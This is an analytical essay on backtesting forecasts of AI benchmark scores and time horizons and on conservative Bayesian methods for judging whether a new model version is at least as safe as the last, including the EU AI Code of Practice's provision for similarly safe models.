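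The models were 133 days apart, so the trend baseline gives 162 + 14 × 133/365 = 167.1. A forecaster could instead count releases. The earlier Pro versions of OpenAI's models, which use extra computation, had gained an average of 3.6 points per release, and one more gain of that size gives 165.6. But OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 Sol between the two models. If that counts as a release, Astra was two releases away and the forecast is 169.2. A forecaster could also use OpenAI's own pace per year. Its best score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162 in April, about 17 points a year, which gives 168.2.

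| Forecast for GPT-6 Astra | ECI | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 162 | −5.0 |
| 3.6 points per release, one release | 165.6 | −1.4 |
| Whole frontier, 14 points a year | 167.1 | +0.1 |
| OpenAI's own pace, 17 points a year | 168.2 | +1.2 |
| 3.6 points per release, two releases | 169.2 | +2.2 |

All four forecasts of growth beat the forecast of no change, and the frontier trend was almost exactly right. But this is only one case, and an easy one. Over 133 days, any rate between 10 and 18 points a year gives a forecast between 165.6 and 168.6, so the result hardly distinguishes a good estimate of the trend from a mediocre one. Epoch AI also revises its scores, because a new result can change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark and therefore the estimated capability of every model tested on it. OpenAI's o1 has 142.3 points in one edition and 142.7 in a later one, a bigger difference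 than the frontier trend's error of 0.1.

Ho and colleagues published their slope in 2025, so it provides a stricter test. GPT-4 scores 125.8 on the ECI and GPT-5 scores 150, which makes one of the paper's units roughly 23 ECI points. The paper's rate of 0.55 units a year is therefore about 12.7 points a year, which gives a forecast of 166.6 for Astra. The ends of the rate's confidence interval give forecasts of 165.8 and 167.6.

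Forecasts from past trends are much less accurate over longer periods. Epoch AI found that the best score had grown about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year, so the earlier rate must have been about 8. At 8 points a year from GPT-4's score in March 2023, the forecast for September 2026 would be about 154, which is 13 points too low. Forecasting a release four months away doesn't require knowing whether progress is about to speed up, but forecasting three years ahead does, and the trend can't be used to predict that.

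### A backtest on time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks to measure each task's length, then runs the model on the same tasks. The arithmetic below uses only Anthropic's models.

In the table that METR published in January 2026, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, released 273 days later, had 320. That is log₂(320/60) = 2.4 doublings, or one every 113 days. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5, so the forecast is

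320 × 2^(73/113) ≈ 500 minutes

METR measured 719. The forecast was much better than a forecast of no change, but the measured value was still 44% higher.

That miss is within the uncertainty about the starting point. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 was 170 to 729 minutes, which includes the measured value for Opus 4.6. If the forecaster applies the same growth to both ends of that interval, her forecast for Opus 4.6 is about 270 to 1,140 minutes. Most of the uncertainty in this forecast comes from uncertainty about how capable Opus 4.5 was.

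In March 2026, between the two measurements, METR also made a correction to its method that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. A forecaster in January could not have predicted this change. If it lowered Opus 4.5's value by the full 20% and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unchanged, the forecast for Opus 4.6 would fall to about 380 minutes and miss by more.

This backtest can't be taken a step further, because the same trend, starting from 719 minutes, passes 16 hours after about seven weeks, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. METR could only report "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, which it added in May. That result is consistent with the trend, but also with a much faster one.

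### Whose trend to extend

A forecaster can extrapolate from the developer's own past scores or from those of the whole frontier. The frontier's rate was more accurate in both backtests. For Astra, it gave an error of 0.1 points, compared with 1.2 for OpenAI's own yearly pace. For Opus 4.6, METR's estimate for the whole frontier since 2024, a doubling every 89 days, gives 565 minutes, while Anthropic's models alone give 500. The measured value was 719. Two cases can't settle which method is better, especially since the differences are small compared with the measurement error.

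The frontier's rate may still give better forecasts than the developer's own rate. A rate estimated from two or three of a developer's models depends heavily on whether one of them was unusually good. Developers also stay close to each other in capability. In Ho and colleagues' ranking, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is between four and five months of progress at the usual rate. If a developer neither pulls far ahead nor falls far behind, its rate over several years has to be close to everyone else's, and an unusually fast or slow year is partly luck. The partial pooling described for rollbacks applies here too, and with so few models from each developer, it would give most of the weight to the industry's rate.

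But the frontier trend forecasts only the best model available on a given date, and it leaves out every release that failed to set a record. A forecast for a particular release has to allow for the possibility that it won't set one. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, yet Ho and colleagues give o1 a capability of 2.28, at its high setting, and GPT-4.5 only 2.09. GPT-4.5 was not a successor to o1 in the usual sense, since it belonged to a line of models that answer without long reasoning, but anyone who had extended OpenAI's trend to its next release would have forecast a rise.

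The developer's own record is more useful for forecasting a particular skill. Claude models tend to do better on SWE-bench Verified than their general capability predicts and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images. Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench, and at least one did worse on SWE-bench Verified. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. If the pattern persists, a forecaster could estimate the general rate of progress from the whole frontier, then adjust each benchmark forecast by the developer's usual deviation. Neither backtest above covers that combination.

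### A benchmark with no past

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

In March there were scores from only one date, so the trend baseline had no slope to extrapolate. A forecast of no change would have been wrong by 62 points within six months. A general capability score would not have helped much either. Converting it into a benchmark score requires knowing how difficult the benchmark is, and when every model scores near zero, the forecaster knows only that it is too hard for all of them. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their newest benchmarks and think their method probably overestimates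 how difficult those are. A forecaster who relied on such an estimate would expect progress to start later than it does.

By late July there were two data points. A straight line through them gives about 40% for early September, and an S-curve gives about 66%. Astra scored 62.7%, which is close to the S-curve's figure, but this is weak evidence for the S-curve because the two points came from different models, it is hard to tell from a score of 0.50% where the curve starts, and nobody could have known in July which curve to trust.

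The test conditions were an even larger source of uncertainty. ARC Prize obtained the 62.7% with its Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the environments, and uses that score to compare Astra with other models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's context. Because the two scores differ by 37 points, a forecast of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score that doesn't name the harness could be nearly right for one and far off for the other.

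People create benchmarks like this one because models have nearly reached the top of the old ones. As a result, the tests with the longest records are often the least informative about a new flagship, and the most informative tests have hardly any record. (Whether sudden jumps reflect abilities that emerge all at once is a separate argument.)

### The 2025 survey

Human forecasters can use information that no curve contains, such as rumours, research papers and what developers are trying to improve. The largest recent test of them on these questions is a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). The respondents were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. AI Digest had recruited most of them through its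 own posts and newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

Epoch AI's analysis gives these results for the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
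| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was nearly exact for two benchmarks, too high for one and too low for two. All five forecasts were far better than a forecast of no change. On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the respondents' forecasts were within 4 points of those Pimpale and colleagues made from Elo ratings and release dates, and erred in the same direction. The respondents' extra information does not seem to have helped them much on these two benchmarks.

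The median FrontierMath forecast of 40% looks better than it was because it combines early forecasts that were far too low with later ones that were slightly too high. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3, which scored about 24% on a benchmark where the previous best was 2%. Binksmith and colleagues found that this score already exceeded the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. People who responded after the announcement forecast much higher scores, which were somewhat too high according to Epoch AI. A single release can change a short trend so much that a forecast made a month earlier becomes useless.

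Survey respondents also forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was several months out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8 times from the corrected figure. Even tripling that figure gives only $19.2 billion.

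Respondents made the opposite error about public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did, up from about 0.4%. The same respondents were roughly right about test scores, yet they got revenue wrong by a factor of two and public concern wrong by a factor of three. Even an accurate forecast of capability leaves a lot of uncertainty about how people will respond.

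One respondent, who wrote about the experience on the blog Planned Obsolescence, had forecast benchmark scores somewhat too high and revenue far too low. The same post mentions a common view that people make the opposite errors, underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating how useful AI will be.

### Whether the errors were calibrated

Some respondents also gave 80% intervals. These contained the true value 87% of the time for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. The average across the five benchmarks was 81%, very close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated intervals. The share was 73% for public salience and only 58% for revenue.

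The 81% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the nearly 700 intervals behind it cover only five outcomes, and one good year for AI raises all five. If progress in 2025 had been a little faster, most respondents could have missed on several benchmarks at once. A fair conclusion is that respondents' intervals for 2025 were about the right width for benchmarks and too narrow for revenue.

The survey's respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models are. The median estimates were 60% for hacking, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. But Binksmith and colleagues had expected to leave the weapons question unresolved because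 OpenAI changed its rating system in April 2025. Without that question, the score is 0.14, so whether the forecasters did better than answering 50% every time depends on how one of the three questions is graded.

### Too fast and too slow

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI automating AI research and reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027. The project's later review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimates that quantitative measures moved at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, at about $20 billion a year, was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

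The 65% is an average over categories, chosen because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. Averaging over the individual predictions gives 75%, and the median prediction was at 84% of the pace. The grade for time horizons also depends on the method, since progress was at 104% of the pace of a central trajectory from the authors' model but only 66% of the pace of the curve they had originally shown, which contained an error. One author explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research at the beginning, so the low grade for that speed-up mostly reflects the revision rather than the rate of progress.

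*AI 2027* mostly predicted faster progress than occurred. During 2025, its authors pushed back their forecasts of when AI would automate coding. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date had moved earlier in three months, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Because *AI 2027* is a single scenario with no intervals, nobody can say whether it was calibrated.

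Forecasters from outside this circle have tended to underestimate how fast AI would improve. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an established record of accurate forecasts). Its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. These included scores on three language-model benchmarks, which rose much faster than most participants had expected, and the date by which an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes of these four questions a probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field 24.6%.

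Four such outcomes out of four would be very unlikely for a calibrated forecaster if the questions were independent. But all four questions depend on the pace of AI progress, so the outcomes are closer to one large surprise than to four. The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than there turned out to be, so they were not simply pessimists about technology.

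The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025, the median expert forecast that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, five years earlier than the median expert had expected. However, a reader commented under the report that the hard set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.

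The panel made a similar error about time horizons. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon so far at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the longest by the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

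Extrapolating the recent trend would have been more accurate here than the median expert forecast, which implied little more than one doubling in eight months, or about one every seven months. That was METR's long-run rate since 2019, but growth had been faster since 2024. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that this measure was doubling every 4.2 months, which gives about 6 hours by the end of the year. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown.

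Forecasts of specific events are harder to assess. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. The State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 of the 69 predictions graded so far as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. In its breakdown of the predictions made up to 2024, those about products and companies did best, at 75% with half credit for partial hits, and those about investment and geopolitics did worst, at 38%. Many of the misses were right about the direction but too early. The report attaches no probabilities to its predictions and deliberately picks unlikely events, so a hit rate of about half could be excellent or poor.

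Of these exercises, only the 2022 tournament compared its forecasters with simple rules like the two baselines used here. The average participant beat neither a forecast of no change nor an extrapolation of the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's and may have beaten the forecast of no change, but it did not beat the trend. The questions covered energy, weapons and disease as well as AI, and the Institute notes that many concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly, which suits simple rules. So the comparison doesn't show that a trend beats experts on AI benchmarks. It does suggest that anyone who claims to predict the next model better than a line through the last few should publish both forecasts before the launch.

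## What one version's safety record says about the next

Every model gets capability scores, so forecasters always have something to extrapolate. But the failures people worry about most are rare, and a developer's only evidence about them may be a very large number of uses in which none occurred. Engineers who assess software for nuclear plants, aircraft and cars often have this kind of record, and they have worked out how much it can count as evidence that a new version is safe.

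### One system that never changes

In the simplest case there is no new version. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing, and asked how likely it is to run for a further time t. They assumed that failures come at random, at a constant rate λ that nobody knows. For a given λ, the chance of no failure in time t is e^(−λt). An assessor who starts out treating every value of λ as equally likely should, after the clean period, give each value a weight of t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging over all the values gives

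P(no failure in t) = ∫ t₀e^(−λt₀) × e^(−λt) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, and a 9% chance of surviving another 10,000. For civil aircraft, a common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. To get an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the assessor would first have to observe the program running for a billion hours without failure, which would take more than a century even with 1,000 copies running at once.

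The even chance assumes that the assessor starts out ignorant of the failure rate. If she has good reasons to expect a low rate, she will give better odds, but most of her confidence will come from those reasons. Littlewood and Strigini describe an assessor who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure but can test for only 1,000. She essentially has to believe the system is that reliable before the test begins.

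A result about safety-critical software may also apply to language models, though this is an inference. If it does, a model that has had 10 million conversations without a certain kind of disaster has an even chance of getting through the next 10 million without one. If its use grows and the next period brings 40 million conversations, the chance is 20%.

### The worst prior that fits

Developers often replace their models, and an assessor then needs some way to link the old version's record to the new version. Ordinary Bayesian inference, like partial pooling, requires a complete prior. Here, that means a probability for every possible pair of old and new failure rates, which hardly anyone can justify. An assessor can usually defend only a statement or two, such as "I am 90% sure that this system fails at most once in 10,000 uses", and infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement.

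Littlewood and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which accounts for all of these priors. The assessor states only the prior beliefs she can justify, chooses the quantity she cares about, and reports the worst value that any prior consistent with those beliefs gives for it.

For the 90% statement, the worst prior puts 90% of the probability on a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% on a system that fails every time. The expected failure rate is then just over 10%. If the system gets through 1,000 uses without a failure, it can't be one that fails every time, so the worst prior is now one that puts the 10% on a failure rate of about 1 in 900. That rate is high enough to raise the expected failure rate, but a system with it would still get through 1,000 uses without a failure about a third of the time. The expected failure rate drops to 0.014%.

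An assessor can't use one pessimistic prior for every question. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the most pessimistic prior for one quantity, such as the expected failure rate, can give an over-optimistic answer about another, such as the chance that the rate is below some limit.

### The no-worse bound

Suppose the old version has been in use for so long that everyone knows its failure rate, *p*. The assessor's no-worse belief, *c*, is the probability she gives to the new version failing no more often than the old one. She can justify nothing else about the new version. Its expected failure rate is

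c × (expected rate if it is no worse) + (1 − c) × (expected rate if it is worse)

If the new version is no worse, its rate is at most p. If it is worse, nothing she has said rules out a failure on every use, so its rate could be as high as 1. The expected rate is therefore at most

c × p + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p)c

With p = 1 in 100,000 and c = 0.9, the bound is 0.000009 + 0.1, or about 10%. Almost all of it comes from the assessor's doubt about whether the new version is at least as safe as the old one. If the old version were ten times safer, the bound would fall only from 10.0009% to 10.00009%. To keep the bound below 2 in 100,000, she would need to be about 99.999% sure that the new version is no worse. Even if she were certain, the bound would be p, so she could claim only that the new version is as safe as the old one.

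A developer would notice within minutes if a new version failed on every use, so that case is of little concern. If the assessor can also show that even a worse version would fail at most once in 1,000 uses, the bound falls from 10% to 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.001, or about 0.011%. That is still about 11 times the old version's failure rate.

A little testing of the new version helps much more than further experience with the old one. The table applies the method of Littlewood and colleagues to the same case, with p = 1 in 100,000, c = 0.9 and no cap on how bad the new version might be.

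| Uses of the new version without a failure | Worst-case expected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 |
| 10 | 1 in 270 |
| 100 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 72,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 96,000 |

The first ten uses cut the bound by a factor of 27. After 100,000 uses, the bound has almost reached the old version's rate of 1 in 100,000. Further testing cannot bring it below that rate, because the assessor's statements are consistent with a new version that exactly matches the old one. To get a lower bound, she would have to justify some probability that the old version was much better than p or had no faults at all. Engineers sometimes argue this for simple protection software, but it would be very hard to argue for a language model.

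Littlewood and colleagues also found that an assessor can be too optimistic if she reuses her beliefs about the old version's failure rate as her prior for the new version, even if she is certain that the new version is no worse. In one of their examples, her beliefs about the old rate average about 1 in 1,000. After 100,000 clean uses of the new version, this shortcut gives an expected failure rate of about 9 in a million, but the worst case consistent with what she knows is 26 in a million. The shortcut gives too little weight to the possibility that the old version was poor and the new one is just good enough to get through the tests.

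### Sixty-nine million miles

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its car is at least as safe, a company relying on driving alone would need 275 million miles without a fatality. A RAND Corporation study had calculated this figure using a standard statistical test.

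The company needs fewer test miles if it has good engineering reasons to trust the car. Suppose its engineering goal is a car at least 100 times safer than human drivers, and before any road test it is 90% confident that it has met that goal. The worst prior consistent with this assigns 90% probability to a car that only just meets the goal and 10% to a car that is very slightly more dangerous than a human driver. The odds in favour of the safe car start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. Each clean mile raises the odds slightly, and 69 million are enough. If the company were only 10% confident at the start, it would need 476 million clean miles.

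The company now updates the car after exactly 69 million clean miles. How far the new version has to drive, again without a fatality, depends on the no-worse belief:

- If c = 1, it needs no further miles, because every old mile counts as a new one.
- If c = 0.99, it needs about 19 million miles.
- If c = 0.8, it needs about 170 million miles. (The paper's formula gives 177 million.)

The last result looks absurd. The company has 69 million clean miles behind it and thinks the new version is probably no worse, yet it has to drive more than twice as far as it did for the first version. The worst prior shows why. It divides the probability between three possibilities:

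| Possibility | Probability if c = 0.99 | Probability if c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions just meet the engineering goal | 89% | 70% |
| Both are slightly more dangerous than human drivers | 10% | 10% |
| The old version is nearly perfect, and the new one is slightly more dangerous than human drivers | 1% | 20% |

Clean miles on the old version are evidence against the second possibility, and 69 million of them cut its weight roughly in half. They aren't evidence against the third, because the old version would have had a clean record in that case too. If c = 0.8, these miles leave the 20% unchanged, and only driving the new version can reduce it.

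The first version also began with an advantage, because the company was 90% confident that it met the engineering goal. For the new version, the company has stated only that it is 80% confident the new version is no worse than the first, which guarantees only 70% confidence that it meets the goal (0.9 + 0.8 − 1). Without any old miles, the requirement would be 194 million miles, so the old record reduces it by only about 17 million.

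An assessor can ignore the old version and start again with 69 million miles if her reasons for being 90% confident in the first design also apply to the new one. If they do, she should say so, because the calculation for c = 0.8 leaves those reasons out. Zhao and colleagues advise comparing the results with and without the old evidence, but they warn against simply throwing it away.

### When a longer record makes things harder

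Surprisingly, in this calculation, more clean miles on the old version eventually increase the number of clean miles the new version needs. The table gives that number, worked out from the paper's formula.

| Clean miles on the old version | c = 1 | c = 0.99 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 million | 79 million | 194 million |
| 69 million | 0 | 19 million | 177 million |
| 360 million | 0 | 0 | 161 million |
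| 10 billion | 0 | 0 | 258 million |
| 20 billion | 0 | 59 million | 359 million |

A car that just meets the engineering goal averages about one fatal accident per 9 billion miles, so an old version that drives 20 billion miles without one is probably safer than the goal requires. Under the worst prior, though, the only possibility in which the old version is that safe is one in which the new version is unsafe. The longer the old version drives without a fatal accident, the more weight that possibility gets.

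In a follow-up paper, *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) expect readers to object to this prior, which makes an excellent car likely to have a dangerous successor simply because it is excellent. They agree that experience would not typically support it, but nothing in the assessor's two statements rules it out. They suggest three explanations for an absurd worst prior. The assessor may have left out something she knows, she may have made a mistake in turning her evidence into mathematics, or the prior may be an extreme version of others that are plausible.

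The rising requirement is thus a reason to question the inputs, not to treat a very long clean record as a liability. A developer with such a record should work out what it knows about the new version besides "probably no worse".

### An exchange rate for old evidence

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (August 2026), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao return to the problem with less demanding numbers. They consider a self-driving car that has operated in a city in winter and will now operate there in summer. The aim is to show that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 driving scenarios. The assessor is 80% confident, separately for each season, that it fails in at most 1 in 10,000. She is also 90% confident that it fails no more often in summer than in winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.

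With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter ones, the paper gives a confidence of 84%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 90%, and adding more barely changes it. Those 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, so on average a piece of old evidence (winter) is worth about an eighth of a piece of new evidence (summer).

The paper omits its proof, and its confidence figures seem too high. Suppose the assessor's beliefs are as follows:

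- 70% that the car fails in 1 in 10,000 scenarios in both seasons
- 10% that it fails slightly more than once in 1,000 scenarios in both seasons
- 10% that it never fails in winter and fails slightly more than once in 1,000 scenarios in summer
- 10% that it always fails in winter and fails once in 10,000 scenarios in summer

These beliefs meet every condition in the paper, but they imply only 85% confidence after 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios without a failure, so 90% can't be the worst case. The exchange rate between winter and summer scenarios is more robust. Under these beliefs, 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 160 summer ones.

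The figure of an eighth depends on each of the assessor's probabilities, which the authors chose for illustration, so it is not a general discount for old evidence. Only the season changes in their example, and they leave changes to the car itself for future work. A new language model is a change to the system, like a change to the car, so the example shows only that partial credit for old evidence is possible.

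### Where the no-worse belief comes from

Everything so far depends heavily on c. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no assessor who had put a number on it, even though people in several industries argue informally that a new system is no worse than the last.

Salako and colleagues describe the kinds of evidence that could support a numerical estimate of how far one version's safety record applies to the next. A new system may come from a better development process but still be an unusually poor product of it. A developer may have fixed known faults, but fixes sometimes introduce new ones. The evidence is strongest when nothing changes except the addition of a safety monitor that can only intervene to make the system safe. The new system then fails only in situations where the old one would also have failed, unless the monitor itself causes a failure.

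By analogy, a developer that adds a filter to an existing language model has a good argument that harmful answers will not become more common if the filter only blocks such answers, though wrongly refused requests may well increase. A developer that trains a new model has a much weaker argument. Better scores on each safety test don't prove that the new model is safer. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a component can be more reliable by its own specification and still make the whole system less reliable, if the specification misdescribes what the system needs.

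Salako and colleagues recommend basing c on how similar changes have turned out in the past, so a developer's release record directly affects it. If a developer has made ten comparable updates and none of them made a certain failure more common, the rule for a short record, (k + 1)/(n + 2), gives a probability of 11/12, or 92%, that the next one won't either. Reaching 99% would take 98 such updates in a row. In the car example, raising c from 92% to 99% reduces the required testing by tens of millions of miles. A record of ten releases can't justify the high values of c at which old evidence greatly reduces testing.

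### What carries over to language models

None of these papers is about language models, so everything in this part is an inference from cars and protection systems. Some of the ways language models differ from those systems make the problem harder, and at least one makes it much easier.

The no-worse bound compares two systems that do the same job in the same environment. But a new language model often has new affordances, and people soon use it for tasks they never gave the old one, so a no-worse belief has to cover the new uses as well as the new model. The designers of the Ariane 5 rocket reused an inertial platform that had worked well on Ariane 4, and Flight 501 failed in 1996. Littlewood and colleagues cite this as a famous case of misplaced belief that a new environment would be no harder than the old one.

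The calculations also assume that failures are independent and happen with a constant probability. This may be reasonable for many accidental errors, but it describes deliberate misuse poorly, because once someone publishes a way around a model's safeguards, thousands of people can copy it the same day. A million conversations without a failure before that day are therefore weak evidence of how often the model will fail in the week after.

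Many failures of language models, however, are common enough to count. The bounds for new versions assume that neither version has ever failed, which is not true of any widely used model if failures include lies, bad advice and harmful answers. Suppose a model deceives its user in 8 of every 100,000 conversations, as in the earlier invented example. In a sample of a million conversations, the developer should find about 80 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 22% either way. It can do this for each version, as OpenAI has done for successive GPT-5 models, instead of arguing from a worst prior. It can then use the previous-rate baseline and check how accurate it was.

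The worst priors are probably too pessimistic, as one result in Salako and colleagues illustrates. Suppose the car company is 90% confident that each version meets the engineering goal, and 80% confident that the new one is no worse than the old. After 69 million clean miles on the old version, their formula requires about 81 million on the new one, compared with 69 million if the company ignored the old version completely. No sensible engineer would demand more testing of the new version because the old one had a clean record. The formula does so because the worst prior includes a chance that the old version was terrible and the new one is excellent. The clean record rules out that possibility, which had counted in the new version's favour.

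Littlewood and colleagues accept that their estimates may be too conservative to use directly. They suggest using them to examine more optimistic arguments, by asking how large c would have to be for their method to reach the same conclusion. If a developer's safety argument works only when c is 99.9%, the developer should be able to explain where that figure came from.

A day of testing would rule out most of the possibilities that make the 10% bound so high, so the bound is not a forecast for any real model. The claim that a longer clean record should increase the testing requirement arises only from the worst-case prior. But doubt about whether the new version is worse still limits what the old record can show, even when the assessor assumes a limit on how bad the new version could be. Direct evidence about the new version is also worth more than the same amount of evidence about the old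 one, unless the assessor is nearly certain that nothing important has changed.

These conclusions matter most for failures too rare to count in testing before launch. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 uses, a developer needs about 300,000 uses of the new version without that failure. It could run that many before launch if it had realistic conversations to test on. To show that a failure happens less than once in a billion uses, it would need about 3 billion, which it could get only from the old version or from the new version after release.

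### The same reasoning in rules

Regulators already let developers rely on an older product's record. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's simplified route for approving medical devices, known as 510(k), a manufacturer has to show that its new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. French railway law similarly requires that changes to a system leave it at least as safe as before. Littlewood and colleagues use both as examples of a no-worse argument and note that nobody seems to have worked out formally how much such arguments can support.

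The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Developers who choose to sign the Code can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, separately for each systemic risk, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control.

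The earlier model first has to count as a "safe reference model". The criteria are:

1. The model was on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out, or it has been through the Code's full risk assessment, its risks were judged acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has its report.
2. The signatory can see enough of the model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies, affordances and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a signatory's own models.
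3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three further criteria:

1. The signatory has looked for risks and does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause this kind of harm.
2. The new model's scores on relevant, up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
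3. No known difference between the models could reasonably be expected to increase the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that it has increased.

The signatory has to allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information, and to justify its use of the provision in its report to the AI Office.

In return, a signatory with a similarly safe or safer model is exempt, for the risk in question, from a duty that applies after release. Normally, it must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and both versions' reasoning where available. The Code's separate appendix on independent evaluators also uses this comparison. The signatory must still carry out the full risk assessment before release, monitor the model afterwards and file a report.

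New flagships usually outscore their predecessors, so most of them should fail the second criterion on any risk that grows with capability. The provision therefore suits smaller models and minor updates, where it is easiest to defend the belief that the new model is no worse than the last. It also covers capabilities, tendencies and safeguards together, which is more than a comparison of failure counts would cover.

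The weakness of the Code's exemption is that it doesn't depend on how sure the signatory is that the new model is no worse. The criteria refer to "known" differences and "reasonably foreseen" scenarios, and a signatory could meet them while privately giving a 10% chance that the new model is worse. The no-worse bound suggests that independent testing of the new model is most useful in that situation, but the signatory no longer has to give independent evaluators access. The Code's drafters could reply that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk, and that evaluators have limited time to spend on models that resemble ones they have already examined. That is a good reason when it is nearly certain that the new model is no worse. The safety margin could help check this, but the Code doesn't say how wide the margin should be.

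### Ten steps in a row

A no-worse argument becomes weaker when developers repeat it. Suppose a developer releases ten successive updates and is 95% sure each time that the new version is no worse than the one before. If the doubts are independent, the probability that none of the ten steps made matters worse is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If a developer is 95% sure that each release is at least as safe as the one before it, and the risks are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten releases is less safe than its predecessor. Over twenty releases, the chance is 64%. To be 95% sure about all ten, the developer would have to be about 99.5% sure about each.

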